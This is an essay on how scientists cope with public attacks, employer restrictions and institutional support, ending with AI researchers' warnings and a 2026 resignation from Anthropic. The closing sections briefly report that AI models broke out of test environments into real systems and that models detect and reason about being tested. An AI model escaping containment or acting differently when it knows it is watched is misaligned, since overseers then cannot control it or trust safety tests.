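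American law makes defamation cases hard for well-known people to win. Mann had to prove that the statements were false and that the writers knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. In 2021 a judge ruled that the two organisations were not liable, but the claims against the writers reached a jury in 2024. Scientific American's *Embattled Climate Scientist Michael Mann Wins $1 Million in Defamation Lawsuit* reports that after a four-week trial, the jury found that both writers had defamed him.

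The jury awarded Mann one dollar from each writer for the harm he had suffered, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn. Mann called the verdict a victory for scientists everywhere, while Steyn's manager took the single dollar as proof that Mann had never suffered any real injury, according to Axios' *Climate scientist wins defamation case against conservative writers* (2024).

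Most of the later rulings went against Mann. In January 2025 the court ordered him to pay about $530,000 towards National Review's legal costs. In March the trial judge cut Steyn's penalty from $1 million to $5,000. He also found that Mann and his lawyers had acted in bad faith by giving the jury false information about lost research funding. One exhibit valued a lost grant at $9.7 million when the correct figure was $112,000. In May the court ordered Mann to pay about $477,000 to the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Simberg.

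Mann (2025) stresses in *Update on NRO Defamation Litigation* that the jury's finding of defamation still stands. On 22 January 2026 the judge set the amount of the sanctions and refused to reconsider his March 2025 order, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

Mann proved that the two writers had defamed him, but the case took more than eleven years and exposed him to costs far larger than the damages. It also gave his critics a judge's finding of bad faith to quote. Few researchers could afford such a case, even with help from a legal defence fund.

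### Which attacks lower trust

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared six kinds of attack. They gave 439 American students a series of scientific claims, each from a named researcher. In one, a Dr Martinez said a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a sentence attacking the research or the researcher. Students rated each claim on a six-point scale, and the team calculated how far each attack moved the average rating.

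| What students read | Change in support for the claim |
|---|---|
| He had made up data in an earlier study | −0.79 |
| He had made up data in this study | −0.70 |
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 |
| He had a financial interest in the result | −0.59 |
| Colleagues considered him sloppy | −0.15 |
| His degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 |

The first four attacks did about equal damage, and the last two made no reliable difference. Telling people that a scientist had been a paid consultant for the manufacturer hurt his claim about as much as telling them he had invented the data. This fits the surveys in which people doubt scientists' motives more than their competence.

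Attacks on competence, which women in the Spanish survey reported more often, may do less to change public opinion than attacks on integrity. This is speculative, because the Spanish attacks were real insults from strangers, while the students read short statements presented as fact. The students also had no earlier opinion of Dr Martinez. An accusation might do less harm to an engineer whom viewers have known for years.

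Crude abuse seems to reduce public trust in the scientists it targets only slightly. Researchers showed 1,246 German internet users two posts by invented scientists, and half of the participants also saw comments that insulted the scientists' intelligence and looks. The insults lowered trust in those scientists from 3.65 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, and the drop was larger among people who already resented academic elites. The insults had no overall effect on trust in scientists in general, or on whether people believed a claim by one of the invented scientists.

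In a separate experiment, Egelhofer (2023) tested the effect of politicians accusing scientists of spreading disinformation. The accusations made only strongly anti-elitist participants less likely to believe the scientific information. Those participants also found the accusing politicians more trustworthy and authentic. A politician can therefore gain from attacking a scientist even if the attack doesn't change what most people believe.

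### Whether it helps to answer

Answering an attack usually seems better than silence, but it may not repair all the damage. Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, ran six experiments in which someone argued against vaccination. The audience's support for vaccination fell most when nobody replied. Correcting the facts or exposing the speaker's misleading technique reduced the damage, but doing both worked no better than doing either one.

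These replies defended vaccines rather than a person. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) tested false accusations against politicians. Participants who read a correction straight away generally believed it, but they still thought less of the politician than people who had never seen the accusation. Personal accusations may damage scientists' reputations in the same way. Neither study tested a scientist defending her own honesty, the case that matters most here.

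It therefore makes sense for a researcher to disclose an awkward fact before a critic does. In the earlier experiment with a flawed study, readers thought better of a scientist's integrity when he revealed the flaw himself. If the engineer once did paid work for the repair firm, she should tell the reporter in the first interview. If the accusation is false, a short answer that people can check, such as a public list of her funders, is probably better than an angry one. She can ignore an insult that twelve people have seen, since replying might show it to thousands more.

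### What happens when researchers withdraw

About 60% of the scientists in Nature's survey and 40% of those in the Australian one said attacks had affected their willingness to speak to the media again. Among the climate scientists who had suffered online abuse, 41% were less likely to post about climate as a result, but 23% were more likely to. Half reported anxiety and a fifth reported depression, according to PBS.

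Some researchers may withdraw before anyone attacks them. Research Professional News' *Researchers in the Netherlands need guidance on coping with public engagement* reports that 35% of Dutch academics surveyed worried about harassment if they publicised their findings or commented on current events. These surveys record what people feel and intend, but none counted interviews before and after an attack, so nobody knows how many scientists actually stopped speaking publicly.

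Reporters still need someone to quote, and the researchers still willing to speak may differ from those who have stopped. Scientists with permanent jobs can take more risks than those without, and people who enjoy a fight will mind abuse less. Pressure can also fall more heavily on one side of a dispute. *Science* found a particularly strong link between harassment and publicly opposing the unproven use of the antiparasitic drug ivermectin against COVID-19.

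Suppose 20 specialists can discuss a disputed drug, and 18 think it is useless while two support it. A reporter who calls one at random has a 10% chance of reaching a supporter. If abuse leads nine of the sceptics to stop taking calls, the chance rises to 18%, although none of the specialists has changed their mind.

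## How employers and scientific institutions help or restrict researchers

Most researchers who speak in public have an employer's backing, and some also get help from organisations that find them interviews, pay their lawyers or deal with threats. This support also has drawbacks. Suppose the dam engineer works for the government's dam safety agency. Working there gives her more authority than a private consultant would have, and the agency's lawyers can defend her. But the agency also licensed the dam, so viewers may suspect that she isn't free to call it dangerous. Their suspicion would be reasonable if the agency decides which interviews she gives.

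Nobody has shown directly that any of the five main kinds of support makes audiences trust a researcher more. Press offices, science media centres and assessment bodies might, because they affect what the public hears, while legal funds and threat protocols mainly protect the researcher.

| Support | What it does | Who usually pays | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press office | Writes press releases, arranges interviews and sometimes vets them | The employer | Accuracy of news reports |
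| Science media centre | Sends expert comments to journalists and holds briefings | Donors, governments or both | Accuracy, but only indirectly |
| Assessment body | Publishes a field's joint judgement | Governments, with unpaid authors | What people believe about the science |
| Legal defence fund | Provides or pays for lawyers | Donors | Individual cases |
| Threat protocol | Brings together security, IT, managers and police | Universities and research funders | How many people used it |

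### Press offices

A university press office can introduce an unknown researcher to reporters, but its job is also to get coverage for the university. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the research they described, and found that a third exaggerated claims about cause and effect. When a release exaggerated, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Exaggerated releases did not attract noticeably more coverage.

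The study can't prove that the releases misled the reporters, who might have exaggerated some findings anyway. Researchers later tried to settle this with a randomised trial, but so many releases departed from their assigned wording that they couldn't make the planned comparison. Even so, scientists usually see a release before it goes out, and correcting it is much easier than correcting twenty newspapers. The engineer should check that the release still includes "within thirty years" and "unless the owner repairs it".

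### NASA and James Hansen's interviews

Press officers can also restrict researchers. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) concluded that the agency's headquarters press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate research between late 2004 and early 2006. In one case, a scientist wanted to announce that the 2005 ozone hole was the fifth largest on record. Headquarters rewrote the opening of the announcement to say that the hole was smaller than in previous years. This was technically correct, but reporters then asked him why the hole was shrinking, and he struggled to answer because his study suggested the opposite.

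James Hansen was much harder to manage. On 6 December 2005, seventeen years after his Senate testimony, he told a conference in San Francisco that two to three degrees of warming could eventually raise sea levels by 25 metres. He added that slowing the growth of emissions could prevent this, and said he was giving his own views, not NASA's. The same day, his institute posted data suggesting that 2005 was the warmest year in a century.

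A National Public Radio programme wanted to interview James Hansen of NASA. George Deutsch, a 24-year-old political appointee in NASA's press office, offered two of Hansen's superiors instead, although neither wanted to do it. When the producers insisted on Hansen, NASA declined. Another press officer warned Hansen's institute of "dire consequences" if he took part.

After ABC News reported the temperature data on 15 December, two senior press officials told the institute by phone that headquarters must approve all interviews and web postings. Managers would have a "right of first refusal", meaning they could take a reporter's request themselves. The press chief at the space centre that oversees Hansen's institute thought headquarters was singling him out, so he put the instructions in an email and asked for confirmation. Both officials later denied receiving it, but investigators found a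 copy on one of their computers.

Hansen told The New York Times that he would ignore the restrictions (*Climate Expert Says NASA Tried to Silence Him*, 2006). A NASA spokesman replied that nobody was trying to silence him, and that government scientists could discuss findings but should leave policy statements to policymakers. The agency had a reasonable concern. As the NASA Office of Inspector General acknowledged, people were bound to connect such a senior scientist's opinions with his job, whatever disclaimer he gave, and NASA would have to answer their questions. Advance notice of his public statements would have been enough to address this concern.

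The attempt to control Hansen failed. He gave about twenty interviews between December and February, eventually including one with National Public Radio, and NASA's refusal of one radio interview led to national coverage and a congressional inquiry. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, soon conceded that the agency had been wrong. His new policy of March 2006 let scientists discuss their work with reporters, but asked them to tell their supervisor and press office, beforehand if possible, and to separate professional conclusions from personal views. It also barred press officers from changing scientific data and let scientists appeal. Other employers could copy these rules, because they let employers prepare for an interview without letting them veto it.

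The restrictions probably harmed lesser-known scientists more than they harmed Hansen. According to ProPublica's *NASA report confirms science distortion*, some told the investigators that they had censored themselves, and others gave up. Hansen was famous and had a supportive director, who advised him to keep to the science. The investigators found no evidence that NASA had interfered with the research, or that senior NASA or White House officials had ordered the press office to play down climate change. No poll appears to have measured how the affair changed trust in Hansen. It may have made him look more independent of his employer, since it was trying to stop him from talking.

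### Science media centres

A science media centre supplies journalists with expert comment and helps researchers deal with the press. The first opened in Britain in 2002, after a parliamentary committee found that sensational coverage was eroding trust in science (Ireland, 2021, *‘I’m ridiculously positive about the media’s coverage of COVID-19’*). Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Japan and Germany later set up their own.

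Before a striking paper is published, a science media centre can send it to specialists under embargo and pass their comments to reporters. It also holds briefings where several experts take questions. In 2020 the British centre organised hundreds of briefings and round-ups of expert comments on COVID-19. For researchers with no media contacts, writing a few careful sentences for a centre is much easier than taking a call from a reporter they don't know.

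The evidence that quoting outside experts helps is indirect. Bossema and colleagues (2019) found that British and Dutch health stories without a new quote from an outside expert had 2.6 times the odds of exaggerating a causal claim, compared with stories that had one. This may be because careful reporters are more likely to seek a second opinion. The study also measured accuracy, not trust in the expert.

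Critics think the centres have too much influence over coverage. Connie St Louis, who ran a science journalism course in London, debated the British centre's director, Fiona Fox, in the Columbia Journalism Review (St Louis and Fox, 2013, *Science media centers & the press, part 1*). St Louis called the centre a public relations agency that set the agenda for overworked reporters, who went to its briefings instead of finding their own stories. She also accused it of holding a biased briefing on genetically modified crops with money from the biotechnology company Monsanto.

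Fox replied that the centre had never run a briefing in return for Monsanto's sponsorship. It took small donations from more than 100 universities, charities, companies, media groups and public bodies, and capped each one so that no donor could control it. She said it published a wide range of views but would not search universities for climate sceptics to create a false balance, and that journalists had no trouble finding outliers themselves.

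Fox's answer is convincing when nearly all specialists agree. It is weaker when a contested risk divides them, because the office that picks five experts for a briefing can make the field look more united than it is, and a reporter short of time may not look for anyone else.

A science media centre can put its speakers' credibility at risk, as a dispute in 2023 showed. According to Wikipedia's *Science Media Centre*, three of the five scientists on a panel that played down the dangers of ultra-processed food had received research money from manufacturers or held key positions in manufacturer-funded organisations. The centre had given journalists the scientists' declarations of interest, but the news coverage left them out. Barnes and colleagues found that audiences hold such interests against a scientist's claim, so scientists who have them should disclose them in the quote itself, for example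 "I've had research funding from two food companies, and I think this study is too small to change anyone's diet."

### Assessment bodies

An assessment body brings specialists together to review a whole field and publish a joint judgement. The best-known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up in 1988. Hundreds of scientists write its reports without pay, and government delegates approve each summary line by line. A researcher who cites the panel is harder to dismiss as one person with an opinion, because she is reporting the judgement of a field. She can also say exactly where she disagrees with the panel.

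Knowing that scientists agree changes what people think, but only a little. In an experiment with 10,527 participants in 27 countries, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message made people's estimates of that agreement clearly more accurate. It raised belief in climate change and worry about it very slightly, and did not reliably change support for public action. The team did not test whether people trust an individual scientist more when she cites a joint report.

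These bodies are too slow for an emergency, since a full climate assessment takes years. Government approval of the text can also make a report look political, although it makes the findings harder for those governments to disown later. A mistake in a joint report can embarrass every scientist who relies on it. In January 2010 the climate panel admitted that its 2007 report had wrongly suggested that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. That July its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, wrote to the scientists writing the next report, advising them to "keep a distance from the media". One of them published the letter, and Pachauri had to explain that they were free to discuss their own work. Like NASA, the panel drew attention to its own secrecy by trying to control what people said.

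### Harold Denton at Three Mile Island

In an emergency, a government may choose one person to explain what is happening. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, played down the accident. That morning the state's lieutenant governor told reporters that everything was under control, but in the afternoon he said the situation was more complex than the company had led him to believe.

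Two days later officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, misinterpreted a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. After hours of confusion, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave. Many others left too. At a press conference that day, a company vice-president said he didn't know why he had to tell reporters "each and every thing that we do".

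President Carter sent Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, to the plant that afternoon. The White House arranged for Denton alone to speak about the reactor and for the governor to speak about evacuation, and the company stopped giving its own briefings. Kershner's *Harold Denton* (1979) describes the angry reporters and hostile questions at Denton's first news conference. The New York Times' *Harold R. Denton, Voice of Comfort at Three Mile Island* (2017) describes him as a faceless official who became a very visible spokesman overnight. When Carter visited on 1 April, two days after Denton arrived, the governor's press officer introduced "Harold Denton, who you now know well", according to the transcript *Three Mile Island press conference* (1979).

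Denton's hardest test came the night before Carter's visit, when the Associated Press reported that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might become explosive. He told reporters that there was no immediate danger, although the NRC's own specialists were still arguing about it. The next day they worked out that the pessimists were wrong, because the oxygen needed for an explosion could not build up. If the reactor had exploded, Denton would probably be as notorious as the experts who reassured Japanese viewers in 2011.

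Thornburgh, quoted in Power Magazine, thought people believed Denton because of his "easy manner, apparent candor, and ability to speak plain English". It also helped that Denton had engineers on the site and the president's backing, and that he didn't work for the company people distrusted. His agency, the NRC, was hardly neutral, since it had licensed the plant and caused the evacuation scare, and Denton had been among the officials who favoured evacuation that morning. But audiences seem to have compared him favourably with the company.

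Most of the evidence for Denton's success is praise from officials and reporters who were there. That praise may reflect his manner, the use of a single spokesman, or relief that the danger passed, and the evidence can't separate these. Relying on one source is also risky. When the Japanese government withheld its fallout forecast in 2011, residents had no independent one. A single official spokesman is useful when several offices are contradicting each other about facts that only one of them has access to, but there is much less reason to stop outside scientists from commenting.

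### Christian Drosten's podcast and the attack by Bild

The German virologist Christian Drosten had a large audience and plenty of time to address it, which few researchers get. He directed the virology institute at Berlin's Charité hospital and was an expert on coronaviruses. In February 2020 the public broadcaster NDR asked him to make a podcast, and every weekday a journalist questioned him for about half an hour. The director of the podcast told KPBS (2020) that most people listened to the end. Listeners had streamed the episodes 41 million times by May.

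*My daily dose of sedation* (Gaiser and Utz, 2022) analysed YouTube comments on 20 episodes from the first three months. Listeners praised his expertise and clear explanations, and many said the podcast calmed them. They also liked him for saying when he didn't know something, when a question was outside his field and when he had made a mistake. This fits the experiments on admitting uncertainty, but people who comment on a podcast are mostly fans and opponents. Only 50 of the roughly 2,900 classified remarks were about trust, compared with 780 that expressed gratitude.

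Another 457 remarks were critical. Most of them came in the last five episodes, when infections were falling but Drosten was still warning of a second wave. Some commenters brought up his warnings about swine flu a decade earlier. Others called him a tool of Bill Gates or of the government, which he was advising. His access to Chancellor Angela Merkel gave people reason both to listen to him and to suspect him.

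On 29 April Drosten released a draft study, not yet peer-reviewed, suggesting that children might be as infectious as adults. Several statisticians criticised his methods. On 25 May Bild, Germany's most-read newspaper, sent him their criticisms and gave him an hour to respond. He posted the request on Twitter and said he had better things to do. Bild then published an article calling the study "grossly wrong". *How not to cover science* (Kohler, 2020) reports that Bild had taken the statisticians' comments out of context and that they distanced themselves from the article. Kohler thought Bild was also targeting Merkel.

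Drosten answered in the podcast the next day. According to epd medien (2020), he said the critics had been right to point out that his statistical methods were rough, and explained that his team was revising the study. He also told listeners that the scientists Bild had quoted did not support its story. Drosten had made his own mistake by including the reporter's contact details in his tweet, and Bild complained about it.

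In September the German Press Council, the newspaper industry's complaints body, reprimanded Bild. Deutscher Presserat's *12 Rügen* (2020) explains that the experts' comments did not justify the words "grossly wrong", that the article did not mention that the study was a draft, and that an hour was too short a time to respond. The decision is valuable because it came from people with no stake in Drosten's reputation. But it took more than three months, whereas the podcast let him reply within a day to an audience that already knew him.

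German polls suggest that the attack did not greatly damage trust in science. *An anchor in troubled times* (Bromme, Mede and colleagues, 2022) reports that trust in a regular national survey rose substantially at the start of the pandemic, then slipped a little, but was still higher in November 2020 than before the pandemic. These figures can't isolate the effect of the podcast or of Bild, and they don't measure trust in Drosten himself.

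In the podcast, an NDR journalist questioned Drosten but often did not challenge his answers. This gave him room to explain but made the podcast a weaker test of his views. *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* summarises safeguards he later set out for scientists who advise governments. Scientists should keep advice separate from opinion, record the advice they give and avoid promising too much. A written record could be particularly useful to a scientist accused of saying whatever the government wanted.

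### Legal defence funds

Legal defence funds help researchers who face a lawsuit or a demand for years of emails. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund began in 2011 as an effort to raise money for Michael Mann's legal costs, and now offers climate scientists free, donor-funded legal advice. A university's own lawyers represent the university, whose interests may differ from the researcher's. If a campaigner demands a researcher's emails, her employer may prefer to hand them over quickly, while she may want to protect private messages from colleagues. Researchers can ask whom the university's lawyers would represent before a dispute arises.

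Changing the law can protect more people than a legal defence fund can. Peter Wilmshurst's case helped the campaign for England's Defamation Act 2013, which protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific journals unless the author acted with malice. This wouldn't have covered Wilmshurst's remarks, which he made to a journalist, but the act also has a defence for publications in the public interest.

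The evidence on legal funds comes from individual cases. The funds can save a researcher from financial ruin and perhaps deter some opponents from suing. There is no evidence that they improve anyone's credibility, and even Mann's successful lawsuit gave his critics more to use against him.

### Protocols for threats

A good protocol names one person to whom researchers can report threats. If a stranger emails a dam engineer her home address with a threat, she reports it once to that person, who tells the police, asks IT staff to filter her messages and save the evidence, and has her contact details removed from the university's website. A colleague reads her inbox for a few days so that she doesn't have to. The support team tells her head of department about the threat before anyone demands that he fire her.

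In November 2022, the Netherlands' universities, main research funder and academy of sciences launched WetenschapVeilig (SafeScience), a national website and helpline that refers threatened academics to the right person at their own institution. According to Times Higher Education, the service aims to get them support within one working day and has a 24-hour number for emergencies.

By the end of 2023, institutions had taken 45 one-off and 14 longer-lasting security measures, according to Leiden University's *Dozens of security measures for academics* (2024). IO+'s *Scientists reluctant when it comes to climate change pronouncements, new report shows* describes measures ranging from deleting contact details to moving people to another location. Only a few dozen scientists had used the scheme's website, and Cursor's *Universities* reports that the universities considered these cases the "tip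 of the iceberg". The number may be low because few academics knew about the scheme, or because many did not think their case was serious enough.

The United States has no equivalent national service. In 2024 two professors, Rebekah Tromble and Kathleen Searles, founded the Researcher Support Consortium, which offers universities a toolkit. Inside Higher Ed's *Researcher Support Consortium Launched to Fight Intimidation* (2024) reports that Tromble had been a target of online abuse herself. The consortium recommends that universities set up a reporting form and a support team in advance, with staff from IT, communications and other departments. It also advises them to consult the researcher before they respond. Tromble says almost everyone she and Searles interviewed found isolation the hardest part.

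Many universities already have staff who could support researchers who are harassed. Academica's *How universities can address online harassment* describes a proposal that covers physical safety, cybersecurity, mental health, communications, legal help, equity and human resources, and calls for better coordination between them. A protocol may therefore require little more than staff time until a researcher needs protection at home.

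These schemes plausibly make researchers safer and less isolated, and may keep some of them speaking in public. *Supporting researchers facing online harassment*, from the New Zealand Science Media Centre, reports that researchers who had suffered abuse said their institution's backing was key to reducing the harm. But none of the published figures show whether the schemes have these effects, because they count reports and measures without comparing researchers who had support with similar ones who didn't. The effect on credibility is just as uncertain. If the engineer's agency defends her publicly, some viewers may take it as a sign that she is reliable, while others may think the agency is just protecting an employee. No experiment seems to have tested which reaction is more common.

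## How AI researchers have fared in the media since 2023

Several of the best-known researchers to warn the public about AI left a technology company before doing so. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had resigned from Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. He posted a correction the same day because he thought the article implied that he had left to criticise Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. Few researchers can speak from as secure a position as Hinton, who was 75 and no longer needed an employer, and who won the Nobel Prize in physics the following year.

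In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, cause or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

The executives' names helped make the statement news around the world, but they also led people to ask why the executives were still building products they thought might kill everyone. Some critics thought the warning was advertising because it made the products sound powerful. Others suspected that large companies wanted rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Experts also disagreed about the risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared computing's highest award with Hinton and thought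 the fear of extinction was baseless.

### What AI companies let their staff say

AI companies pay researchers partly in equity, a stake in the company that becomes theirs, or "vests", over time. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

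Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity. The company soon released former staff from the promise. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way of reaching directors, regulators and outside experts, and to protect staff who went public after those routes had failed. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, then admitted that some of its own severance agreements had banned criticism of the company. It said it would not enforce those terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

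Staff still have to keep company secrets, and people can disagree about what is secret. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that his earlier complaint to the board about poor security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the complaint was the reason.

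Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. But it mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it has no provision for announcements on social media. It would do little to help a researcher who trains models and wants to warn the public.

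### A resignation in seven posts

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X, formerly Twitter, that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means AI that is far more capable than humans at almost everything.

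Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon's argument was narrower than this line suggests. Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should be making that decision alone, and he was leaving the industry altogether.

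*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, put the audience at more than 100 million people overnight. That is probably too high, because X counts views and one person can account for several. The view count still passed 115 million within a day and reached 173 million by 25 September, so about two-thirds of the views came on the first day.

Scientific seniority can't explain the thread's reach. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, put its views at 28 times those for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Leike, a much more senior figure than Coxon, had jointly led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI. He made a similar complaint when he left in May 2024, accusing the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. In Italy, too, scientific standing did not predict which of the most-quoted experts got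 the most pandemic coverage.

The timing may have mattered more. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried by September. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. People outside the industry had started to wonder whether they should be paying attention. This explanation is plausible, but Lambert wrote it after the event, and he doubts that anyone, including Coxon, expected the thread to spread so far.

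According to Lambert, Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. An exclusive lets one outlet publish first and gives its reporter time to ask questions, which helps a source with a complicated point to make. But Coxon did not answer messages from the Associated Press, whose reports appear in newspapers around the world, so its story had to rely on what he had already written.

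### What he gave up and what he had seen

The next day Coxon spoke to Axios. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Equity there starts to vest after six months, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her.

This was a good answer to the old accusation that warnings about AI are marketing, because it was specific and had cost him money. The experiments on climate scientists' carbon footprints suggest that audiences care whether speakers act on their own warnings, and Coxon had. He also disclosed that he still held equity in OpenAI. That gave him a financial reason to want its value to rise, yet he had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Under the agreement that OpenAI dropped in 2024, he might have had to stay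 silent to keep that equity.

Mills's headline, like other coverage, called Coxon a whistleblower. The word usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, but Coxon told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This fits his claim that neither company was acting responsibly if he thinks racing is itself irresponsible, even when a company follows all its procedures. But people who read only the headline would expect evidence of a cover-up, and might feel cheated when they learned there was none.

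His most useful testimony was that models now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it, which he described as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently outside one, which makes safety tests less reliable. Other researchers can check his claim, unlike a forecast about the end of the decade.

### Anthropic's response

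When Coxon resigned in protest, Anthropic's staff publicly agreed with the complaints, which companies usually play down. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend), replied on X that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

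The figure is Hubinger's personal judgement, and it is higher than most of his profession would give. Katja Grace led a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, in which the typical estimate was between 5% and 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Those questions covered a permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction, and some set no deadline. Hubinger gave a higher probability to a worse outcome in a shorter time. His job gives him better information about unreleased models than most of those researchers had, but he also works among people who share his assumptions.

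This forecast changed as people repeated it. In paddo's summary, Hubinger had put the risk of extinction at over 10% "this decade", but he had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years is only about 4% over the first four, so the change in wording more than doubled the implied near-term risk. Coxon had written about the end of the decade in his own thread, which probably made the two periods easy to confuse.

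Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for slowing development of the most advanced models while continuing to build them. The two men disagreed about whether someone who accepts the facts should go on working at an AI company, but as paddo observed, they did not really disagree about the facts themselves.

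Amodei had commercial reasons to contradict Coxon, so his agreement is good evidence that people inside the company sincerely hold these fears, but much weaker evidence that the fears are correct. His agreement also helped Coxon. Anthropic made no public attempt to silence him, and reporters could write about what he had said. In 2005, by contrast, NASA's attempt to control Hansen's interviews had turned a scientific warning into a story about censorship. However, people who already believed that AI companies exaggerate their products' power could now quote a chief executive to support their view.

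### The backlash

Within two days, some coverage had turned to Coxon himself. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) wrote that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Lambert reports that people from several camps tried to discredit Coxon using personal details and the data attached to his X account. Better-known researchers who knew him defended his motives.

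*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), written by an activist, is the most detailed account of these attacks. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts, then sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or argued that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Most of these arguments were old, but each surged just after Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay.

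Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. Johnston names the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work, and the *All-In* podcast. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and around the same time President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". But some of the most active posters had no known link to the industry. A few were on the political left and dismissed the fears as industry hype, nearly the opposite of the view that safety campaigners want to destroy the industry.

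Johnston runs the Midas Project, which campaigns for more oversight of AI companies, so he has a cause to promote. He may also have a grievance, because OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025 during the company's legal battle with Elon Musk. He began with accounts that were already spreading these attacks, so he can show who they were and when they posted, but not what share of all the criticism came from people with something to sell. A surge after a famous resignation doesn't prove coordination either, because angry people can respond to the news at the same time without coordinating. Johnston admits that wealthy donors support AI safety groups as well, and that powerful interests on both sides deserve suspicion.

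The campaign against AI safety advocates moved faster than the earlier ones against climate scientists, and a sitting president supported it within weeks. It could also easily make the subject partisan, because Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed Coxon's concerns the day after the thread and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders is one of the best-known left-wing politicians in America, and his support probably made some conservatives warier of Coxon.

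### The allegation about a public relations firm

On 24 September the online publication Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, alleged that a public relations firm with several prominent AI safety advocates as clients had been booking Coxon's interviews. It also said that Coxon had earlier denied working with any outside organisation. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reproduced the announcement on the conservative forum Free Republic. The next morning *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026) repeated the allegation on RedState. RedState and Townhall belong to the same media group, so their stories are not independent signs of public doubt.

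The announcement used the word "receipts", which suggests documents, but cited only what unnamed people had told a reporter. The allegation remains unproven, and even if it is true, its significance depends largely on when Coxon received help. After his posts drew 100 million views, he would have received more requests than he could answer, and there would be nothing sinister in accepting help with them. Help before he resigned would be harder to reconcile with a denial. Two weeks before the allegation, Lambert guessed that Coxon had told advocacy groups about his plans shortly before posting and asked them to spread the word. Lambert considered such requests normal and described what happened as opportunistic media coordination, not a mass political campaign.

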